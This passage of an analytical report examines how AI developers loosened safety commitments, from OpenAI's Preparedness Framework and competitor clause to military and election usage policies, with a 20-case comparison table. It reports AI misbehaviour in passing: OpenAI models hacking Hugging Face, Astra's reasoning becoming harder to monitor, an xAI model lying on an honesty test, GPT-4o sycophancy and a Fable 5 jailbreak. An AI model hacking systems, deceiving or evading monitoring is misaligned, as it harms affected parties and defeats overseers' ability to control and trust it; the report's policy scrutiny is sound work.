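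The disadvantage is that outsiders lost a limit they could understand. OpenAI now chooses a measure and a passing level for each safeguard, and it doesn't promise to publish them. It said it dropped "medium" because the lower grades played no operational part in its work. This is odd, since medium was the limit for release. The limit had probably never mattered in practice, because OpenAI thought its models were too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards. But it also believed this was about to change, so it replaced the limit shortly before it expected to need one.

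Other parts of the framework changed too:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability | Can build working attacks of every severity on all software projects | Can do so for many well-protected critical systems |
| Helping experts create new biological threats | High for any new threat, Critical for a highly dangerous one | Critical for a highly dangerous one; no High threshold |
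| Automated AI research | Critical if a model can do AI research fully autonomously | Critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |
| Timing of tests | Throughout training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during development if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors examine the test results | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
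| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |

The new hacking threshold is stricter on OpenAI, because a model can reach it without being able to attack all software. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in 2026, might not have met the 2023 definition. Most of the other changes in the table loosened the requirements on OpenAI.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure clearer but thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how confident it had to be in its safeguards. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for hacking, and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

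### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI graded how persuasive its models were by comparing them with people. A model rated medium could write something about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece. One rated high would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, while one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI used a high persuasion score as its first worked example of a model it would hold back.

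Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify. It now handles it through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it supports laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

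This reasoning works fairly well for the middle of the old scale. Large numbers of slanted articles do gradual damage, and it is hard to connect any one model to thousands of deaths. The reasoning works less well at the top, where OpenAI had described a model that would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries. OpenAI could have removed the lower grades and kept the critical one as a warning level. The old category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which matter for cyberattacks as well as politics.

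Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. It also cited research from Cornell University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. That result was benign, but it is evidence that chatbots can change firmly held beliefs. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. But under the Preparedness Framework, no persuasion score would now stop a release.

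### The terms of the competitor clause

The 2023 framework had no rule about competitors. The new clause covers cases where another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the changes, mentions only a release, but under the clause's full wording a rival's unreleased model could also count.

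OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

1. OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

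These are substantial conditions, and the public acknowledgement is especially useful because it lets outsiders examine the decision. But OpenAI makes every judgment itself and doesn't promise to announce the change before making it. It also hasn't promised to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves. This matters because a rival can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but not one that people have downloaded, and OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between the two.

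Fortune reported that critics of the change included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The Decoder noted that the new framework came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. If those reports were accurate, the clause's heavy reliance on OpenAI's own assessment is more worrying.

### Has OpenAI used it?

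As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause. When it released Astra in September, it argued that the model's own safeguards were sufficient and didn't cite a competitor's release as a reason to require less. Astra's release would have been an obvious occasion to use the clause, since it was the first Critical model OpenAI had released.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their protections. OpenAI can take this into account without announcing an adjustment or showing that it remains more protective. It promises to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them. The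 lack of an announcement therefore suggests that OpenAI hasn't formally lowered its requirements, but competitors' releases may still have affected what it considers sufficient.

### When a rival makes a safeguard useless

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable models, and 100 people want to use one for a serious attack. They all try A first, and anyone A stops then tries B. If B has no safeguards, all 100 get help whatever A does. A's filter only inconveniences them, and it also blocks harmless requests from other users. A could therefore remove the filter without making the world more dangerous.

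Now suppose B's safeguards stop 80% of attackers and A's stop 95%. Of 100 attackers, five succeed with A. If the other 95 then try B, and each has an independent one in five chance, another 19 succeed, for a total of 24. If A weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 81%, 19 succeed with A and about 16 more with B. The total rises to about 35, although A is still more protective than B.

The increase would be smaller if the same skilled people could defeat both companies' safeguards. In the extreme case, the 20 best attackers can get past B, and anyone who can get past A, even after its change, is one of them. The same 20 people then succeed before and after the change. To meet its condition on overall risk, OpenAI would therefore need evidence about whether its safeguards stop people whom the rival's would let through, not just evidence that the rival's are weak.

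Real attackers also don't all switch to the rival's model, because some will give up or get caught while trying again. And the rival's model has to be capable of the same dangerous task, which developers can test. Anthropic ran that kind of comparison in June 2026, when it gave weaker models the problems from the Fable 5 jailbreak. A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because of a competitor should have to provide at least that much evidence.

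### What happens if both companies have the clause

Critics of such rules fear that when one developer weakens its safeguards, others will have a reason to do the same. OpenAI promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and said this was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety".

If both companies promise to remain more protective than the other whenever they use the clause, the less protective company can't use it to weaken its safeguards. Suppose company A stops 95% of attackers and company B stops 80%. A may drop to just above B's level, for example to 81%, but B can't use the clause to go lower because it is already less protective than A.

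If developers don't have to keep their safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, they could keep weakening them in response to each other. If developer B lowered its safeguards to 80%, A could go down to 75%, B could respond with 70%, and so on. Until February 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had a clause allowing weaker safeguards in response to a rival's release, but Anthropic's didn't require it to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

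Even with the condition, the companies have to measure their safeguards accurately. Suppose each company overestimates its own safeguards by five percentage points and aims to stay one point ahead of the other. Company A sees company B at 80% and weakens its safeguards until it believes they stop 81%, when they really stop 76%. B makes the same mistake and ends up at 72%, and A then goes to 68%. Protection falls by four points at every step, even though each company believes it has kept its promise.

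Mistakes like this are quite likely because no single score measures how strong a company's safeguards are. One company may have stricter filters while the other vets its customers more carefully, and each can conclude that its own approach is better. Developers also rarely publish how many harmful requests their filters miss, as Anthropic's biology update showed. OpenAI's promise to share supporting information would help, but OpenAI can't share a rival's private test results.

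If a third company enters the market with an equally capable model that stops only 50% of attackers, A and B can both drop to stopping 51% and still be more protective than the newcomer. The clause compares OpenAI with the developer whose carelessness triggered it, rather than with the industry's average or best, so the least careful company's safeguards determine the minimum for the others.

OpenAI's condition would therefore stop safeguards from declining between two companies that measured them well and followed the same rule. In an industry with new entrants and no agreed measure, it would probably only slow the decline. The condition also offers the least protection when a rival has no safeguards at all, which is when the case for weakening safeguards is strongest, because almost any filter would be more than the rival has.

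The condition on overall risk could prevent some of this, but only if OpenAI compared every proposed change with the safeguards in place before the first reduction. Otherwise a series of small steps could each pass, as in the staged release of GPT-2.

OpenAI has more recently argued for common rules because, it says, a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among leading developers, backed by governments, so that safety keeps up with capability. The company has also proposed thresholds that developers would pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, a news summary published on 1 December 2026.

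This is a better response to the same problem, because a careless rival would be breaking a shared rule instead of giving everyone else a reason to relax their safeguards. But OpenAI hasn't settled where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. It had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical, but it released Astra under the April 2025 version, which includes the competitor clause.

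## Changed rules for customers: weapons, military work and election campaigns

OpenAI's competitor clause deals with dangers that a company can at least try to measure. Developers also restrict some uses of their models for partly moral reasons, such as a reluctance to help build weapons or sway elections. They put these limits in usage policies or in published principles about their own conduct, and can change either by editing a web page. The reasons they give for changes often concern their customers' freedom, as with OpenAI's shelved plan to allow adult content, or the governments they want to work with.

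| Change | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others, for example by developing or using weapons |
| Google, February 2025 | A list of technologies Google would not build, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance | A promise of human oversight and other checks, in line with international law and human rights |
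| Anthropic, November 2026 | No personalised campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data | No general ban on targeting; bans on deceiving voters and misusing private data remain |

OpenAI and Anthropic each lifted a ban on an entire category of use but kept bans on particular harms. An outsider can easily check a ban on a category of use, because they only need to know whether the customer is an army or a campaign, but such a ban also blocks harmless work. Banning only particular harms blocks less work but leaves the company to judge what counts as harm.

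### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses on 10 January 2024, in a larger rewrite of its usage policies, and didn't announce the change. The public learned of it two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted to make the policies clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said armed forces still couldn't use its models to develop weapons or injure people, but wouldn't say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

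OpenAI later gave Verdict a more specific reason. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the old policy hadn't made clear whether such work was allowed. This complaint is fair, but OpenAI could have fixed the problem with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Deleting the whole phrase allowed for far more than DARPA's software tools.

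Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the timing of the change notable given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

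Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that language models are biased and often invent facts, so using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. She had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, so the company knew about the problem. OpenAI could have answered her objection with evidence that its models had become reliable enough, but it offered none. The reasons it gave in 2024 were about clarity and its mission.

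OpenAI's old ban may have been weaker than it looked. The Intercept reported in 2023 that the company wouldn't say whether it would enforce the ban, and later found signs that US military staff were already using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork.

OpenAI's military work has since expanded well beyond cybersecurity. In late February 2026 it agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Read plainly, OpenAI's pre-2024 policy would have prohibited the deal. Sam Altman said OpenAI would still restrict mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but critics doubted that the contract matched his description.

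### Google removes its list

Google wrote its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. It promised not to build four kinds of technology, which Senator Markey's office (2025) quotes in a letter to the company:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
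- technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. That day Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, published a blog post about the company's approach to AI that didn't mention the deletion. Reporters found the deletion by comparing the old and new pages. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the old version. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same blog post, according to Fortune (2025).

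The post's argument was geopolitical. Hassabis and Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership, said democracies should lead in AI, and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to work together. They offered no evidence that AI weapons had become safer or that Google had found a better way to control them.

Their argument also has a gap, because democracies could lead in AI without Google building weapons if other companies in those countries were willing to. By 2026 some clearly were, since OpenAI made its classified-network deal on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic. That makes it harder to claim that one company's refusal leaves a democracy undefended, but it also weakens the case for refusing, because the military gets a similar model anyway. The remaining question is mostly what a company is willing to take part in, and Google's staff had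 answered that differently in 2018.

Current and former employees raised concerns again in 2025. Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch asked Google to explain its reasons, say whether it was already developing weapons, and commit to consulting workers and affected communities before doing anything the old principles ruled out. They also complained that the new wording gave no guidance on what Google would or wouldn't build, which is the main practical loss. Anyone could have compared a missile-guidance contract with the 2018 list and seen a conflict, but under the 2025 principles Google can say that it applied "appropriate human oversight", and an outsider would need to see the project to disagree.

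### Claude and personalised campaigning

Anthropic loosened its election rules in August 2025. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) had banned customers from using Claude to promote any candidate, party or political position, or to lobby officials. The *Usage policy update* (2025) ended those broad bans because users had said they got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic kept the ban on targeting voters, and described the activities it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive".

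Fourteen months later, Anthropic dropped that ban too. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new policy on 8 October, and the policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic said that most of the changes clarified existing rules, and that it revises the policy each year in response to its models' new abilities and customers' feedback. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new policies and found that Anthropic had removed the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and a requirement for human review and disclosure when customers automatically publish AI-written journalism.

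Anthropic gave more notice than OpenAI or Google had, and it keeps its old policies online, but news coverage could easily have misled readers. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) led with a new rule against mistreating Claude, and its summary described the election policy as tightening ahead of the midterms. Parts of the policy did get tighter, but the new version took effect nine days after the vote. This timing was cautious because it kept the old targeting ban in force for the whole campaign.

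Anthropic had evidence to support the stricter parts of its new policy, having caught state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It gathered its scattered rules on such activity into a new section. It can also now act against a customer when it suspects a violation, whereas the old wording referred to violations it had learned of.

Anthropic's published election figures provide much less information about targeting. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That would be about five conversations if the rate applies to the whole sample. The conversations took place while the ban was still in force, so they can't show what campaigns would do without it. Counting conversations also doesn't measure scale, because a campaign consultant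 could use one conversation to write software that sends a million messages.

#### What a campaign may now do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibits false information about candidates and voting, fake endorsements, and attempts to keep people from voting. Customers may not collect or misuse private information such as health data without permission. A campaign that uses the public electoral roll to send different truthful letters to older and younger voters now seems to be within the rules, but one that buys medical records to find anxious voters is not.

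Much real targeting falls between these, because campaigns buy consumer data and combine it with voter records. Anthropic bans building profiles of people for sale or disclosure without their knowledge, but only when the profiles serve a use the policy prohibits elsewhere. Now that targeting isn't prohibited in itself, the ban may not apply to a firm that builds voter profiles for an honest campaign. A separate surveillance rule forbids targeting people without their consent by analysing data about their online activities or associations. Read literally, that rule would cover much of modern campaigning. A campaign manager could reasonably read the policy either way, and Anthropic will have to decide which reading to enforce.

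### The limits Anthropic refused to lift

Anthropic's public policy prohibits weapons design and battlefield management, but since at least 2024 it has allowed the company to agree to different terms with government customers. The Pentagon became a customer in July 2025 under a $200 million contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

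Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, the same week it published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer promised a pause.

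The two limits rested on different kinds of reasons. The weapons limit rested on a claim about technology that could stop being true. Amodei said that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today", Security Management reported. The surveillance limit was about what a government should do to its own citizens. The Decoder reports that Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in return for a binding guarantee that the government wouldn't use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon refused the offer.

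Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement and was only asking to use Claude for all lawful purposes. If so, the weapons limit would have restricted it little in practice. But the department objected to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law, and Anthropic didn't trust the law to be enough.

Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He had also threatened to force it to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The military reportedly still used Claude in its attacks on Iran that weekend, according to Information Age.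 Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The government plans to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

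On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement between the two sides about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's political views. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the contract allowed.

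This reasoning applies to more than the two contractual limits. Every safeguard trained into a model could stop it from doing something a government customer wants, so a court that accepts this as a security risk gives officials strong leverage over any developer that keeps its safeguards. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Anthropic has kept both limits and lost its largest potential military customer.

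### What testing could have decided

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is the easiest to test. A drone that picked the right target 99% of the time would still hit about ten wrong targets in 1,000 strikes. Testers could compare its error rate with that of human operators under the same conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool the system. They couldn't determine how many mistakes are acceptable, but Anthropic could name a result that would change its mind, and the Pentagon could try to reach it.

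Anthropic could also have learned about targeting from an experiment. Researchers could send some voters a standard message and others one that Claude had written for them personally, then compare how many changed their minds. If the personal version won over one more person in 100, a campaign that reached 500,000 people would gain 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. People would disagree about whether that was manipulation or good campaigning, and the result couldn't settle the question. But the researchers could check whether the personal messages left voters with more false beliefs. If they did, even supporters of free political speech could accept that as a reason for Anthropic to restore the ban.

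Testing is least useful for deciding whether to lift the restriction on surveillance. The better Claude becomes at combining purchased data into a picture of someone's life, the stronger the reason to limit that use, so a good test result can't justify lifting the restriction. Congress could settle much of the disagreement by deciding what the government may do with such data. If it banned the government from combining data this way, Anthropic's surveillance limit and the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard would allow nearly the same surveillance.

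## The cases compared: triggers, evidence and decision-makers

The table covers 20 cases, from OpenAI's partial release of GPT-2 in 2019 to Anthropic's new election rules of November 2026. The two rollbacks are at the bottom, and the duration given for them is how long the faulty change was live. The table excludes GPT-4o's return in August 2025 because OpenAI never presented the model's removal as a safety restriction.

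| Restriction or update | Duration | What prompted the change | Evidence published | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Nearly 9 months, 2019 | Little sign of misuse; others had replicated it | Credibility scores, detection rate | OpenAI | Research partners it chose |
| Claude Mythos Preview, wider release | 9 weeks, 2026 | New filters, in Fable 5 | Jailbreak tests | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, private testers |
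| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all use | 18 days, 2026 | A new filter and promises to the government | Comparison with weaker models, block rate | US Commerce Department | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6, public release | 13 days, 2026 | More government testing | OpenAI's tests, not the government's | Disputed | CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, release and some development | 4 weeks, 2026 | New safeguards | Many safety tests | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, private testers |
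| ChatGPT, mental-health limits | Unclear; OpenAI announced the change in October 2025 | Less enjoyable chats; new safeguards | Drop in bad answers, 13 days later | OpenAI | Only clinicians from its own network |
| ChatGPT, erotica | Since 2021, still in force | Wish to give adults more freedom; plan shelved | None | OpenAI | None; its own advisers objected |
| Fable 5, secrecy of the AI-development limit | 2 days, 2026 | Researchers' protests | None on risk | Anthropic | None |
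| Fable 5, biology filter | 2 months, 2026 | Too many harmless requests blocked | 85% fewer fallbacks, no miss rate | Anthropic | Experts commented on the rules only |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity filter | 12 weeks, 2026 | Too much defensive work blocked | Tests of both kinds of error | Anthropic | Trajectory Labs |
| OpenAI's long-running model, staff access | Not disclosed, 2026 | New training and monitoring | Replay of failures, no figures | OpenAI | None |
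| OpenAI's training runs | 2 weeks, longer for the largest, 2026 | New security rules | List of requirements, no test results | OpenAI | METR, on the incident only |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | 16 months | Doubts about its tests; rivals' releases | Reasons only | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | 29 months | Rivals; risk hard to measure | Reasons only | Anthropic's board | None |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Until January 2024 | Wish for clearer rules; work for DARPA | None | OpenAI | None |
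| Google's list of technologies it wouldn't build | 2018 to February 2025 | Global competition | None | Google | None |
| Anthropic's election rules | Loosened August 2025 and November 2026 | Customers' complaints; yearly revision | Rate of violations under the old rules | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic's military limits | Still in force | The Pentagon's demand | None | Anthropic, which refused | None |
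| GPT-4o update | Live about 4 days, 2025 | Users' complaints | Explanation, no sycophancy scores | OpenAI | None |
| Grok's instructions | Live about 2 days, 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Explanation, no test results | xAI | None |

### Patterns in the 20 cases

The developer made the decision in 18 of the 20 cases. The government clearly decided one, the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the remaining case, people still dispute who decided when GPT-5.6 could go public.

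The three fastest changes all followed a public outcry. They were the two rollbacks and Anthropic's decision to stop hiding its limit on AI development. This is a small sample, and it probably overstates the role of complaints, because a table like this won't include a bad update that a company quietly withdraws before anyone notices.

Exit conditions were rare and vague. Six of the cases are written rules that nobody expected to end, and two are rollbacks. Of the other 12, five had some published condition for lifting the restriction: better safeguards for Mythos-class models, a repaired filter for Fable 5, adequate safeguards for Astra, more evidence of alignment for OpenAI's largest training run, and a working age check for erotica. None of the five conditions included a test and a passing score. But even a vague condition can have some effect. OpenAI missed its December launch for adult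 mode partly because its age prediction wasn't ready.

The evidence developers published differs between cases. Anthropic justified its looser biology filter with figures on inconvenience, while OpenAI published figures on bad answers when it relaxed its mental-health limits. Anthropic tested both kinds of error in its cybersecurity filter.

The divide between models and rules is clearer. Developers published at least some test results for all five delayed or suspended models, but none relevant to the change for any of the five written rules they loosened. This is partly because a new rule doesn't immediately change a model, so there is less to test. But the company could still estimate what the old rule had been preventing.

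The companies gave competition as a reason for three of those five changes: the ones to Anthropic's promise to pause, OpenAI's framework and Google's list. Google meant competition between countries more than between companies. The other two changes, to OpenAI's military ban and Anthropic's election rules, were more about what customers wanted to do.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that voluntary rules will always fail under this kind of pressure. She writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' policies, and cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard scaling policies once the policies became inconvenient. Anthropic's promise to pause fits the prediction well. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological weapons, which were also inconvenient, so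 the prediction is too broad if it covers every commitment in such a policy.

Outsiders tested the model or its safeguards in six cases, and a government body took part in four of them. The subject may explain the outside testing better than government involvement does, because all of the six cases except GPT-2 were about hacking. Governments worry about hacking ability, and it is relatively easy to test because an attack either works or doesn't. No independent body tested the changes to rules on mental health, elections or military work.

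### Changes that leave little trace

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 18 of the 20 cases. They also publish more about what they do than other developers, and journalists watch them more closely, so they don't necessarily loosen their restrictions more often.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how much developers leave out when they describe changes to their safety frameworks. He collected every public version he could find from 12 developers, then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

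Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to pause. In its account of the changes, Anthropic identified 28, referred vaguely to another 31, and didn't mention 27. The rate of undisclosed changes is 67% (58 of 86) if the vague cases count as undisclosed, and 31% (27 of 86) if they count as disclosed. One of the changes Anthropic didn't mention was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

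Across the eight revisions for which developers published any account, the rate was 64% on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. OpenAI's 2025 framework did slightly better, at 57% and 24%. But OpenAI did not mention in any of the 12 items in its changelog that it had made optional a commitment to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu examined, and the latest contained 44 material changes.

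Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, just under half of all changes were weakenings. The method also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to stop training. Anthropic did explain its most important change at length. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models gave similar results on a sample, but they might make the same mistakes.

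A weaker text doesn't always mean weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal process, or do the reverse. Without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell which has happened.

Companies can also loosen a restriction without editing it. Gallagher describes how xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

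OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, raised a similar problem. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, which under the Preparedness Framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Zhu's method would miss both cases because the text stayed the same.

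Flexible wording makes this easier. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined both what the framework permits and what it appears to promise, and concluded that it requests some safety measures but requires none. That is a harsh reading, but OpenAI does decide for itself which safeguards are adequate.

Several trackers now record changes as they happen. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Open Terms Archive's *genai eu* checks 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day, but it began in November 2025, too late to record the changes to OpenAI's military ban or Google's list. Neither can detect a filter change that the company doesn't mention in its policies.

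Someone has to test models repeatedly to detect unannounced changes in what they refuse to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks models' refusals across more than 400 social issues. It detected unannounced changes in company policy. The same approach could probably reveal changes to a biology filter. It couldn't reveal a pause in training or a limit on staff access, and the public knows about OpenAI's two pauses only because OpenAI disclosed them.

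### Employees as a check

Employees can see decisions that outsiders can't, and sometimes object in time to change them. This hasn't worked very well at OpenAI, which released the GPT-4o update despite testers' unease and kept working on adult mode after staff raised concerns.

A larger group may have more influence. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, to ask for slower development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI paused part of its training and used the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement. But the hack alone was reason enough for a pause, so it's unclear whether the letter made a difference.

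OpenAI may also have fewer people whose main job is to raise objections. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a reorganisation that moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, although OpenAI says its preparedness team still exists. The reorganisation could help, because warnings from a separate risk team are easy to ignore. But people who assess a model from inside the team that wants to launch it may find it harder to object.

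#### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

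The three gave their side a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they acted within the company's norms and didn't leak a story about Astra's reasoning becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had apparently given each of them a different explanation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
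- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies leaking any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable.
- Wang said OpenAI objected to her opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

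OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

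The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An investigation into a hack produces information that attackers could use, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control who receives it. But the company hasn't said which rules the three broke or how. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself. If so, Korbak may have had to guess how OpenAI's confidentiality rules applied to METR, even if the general rules were clear.

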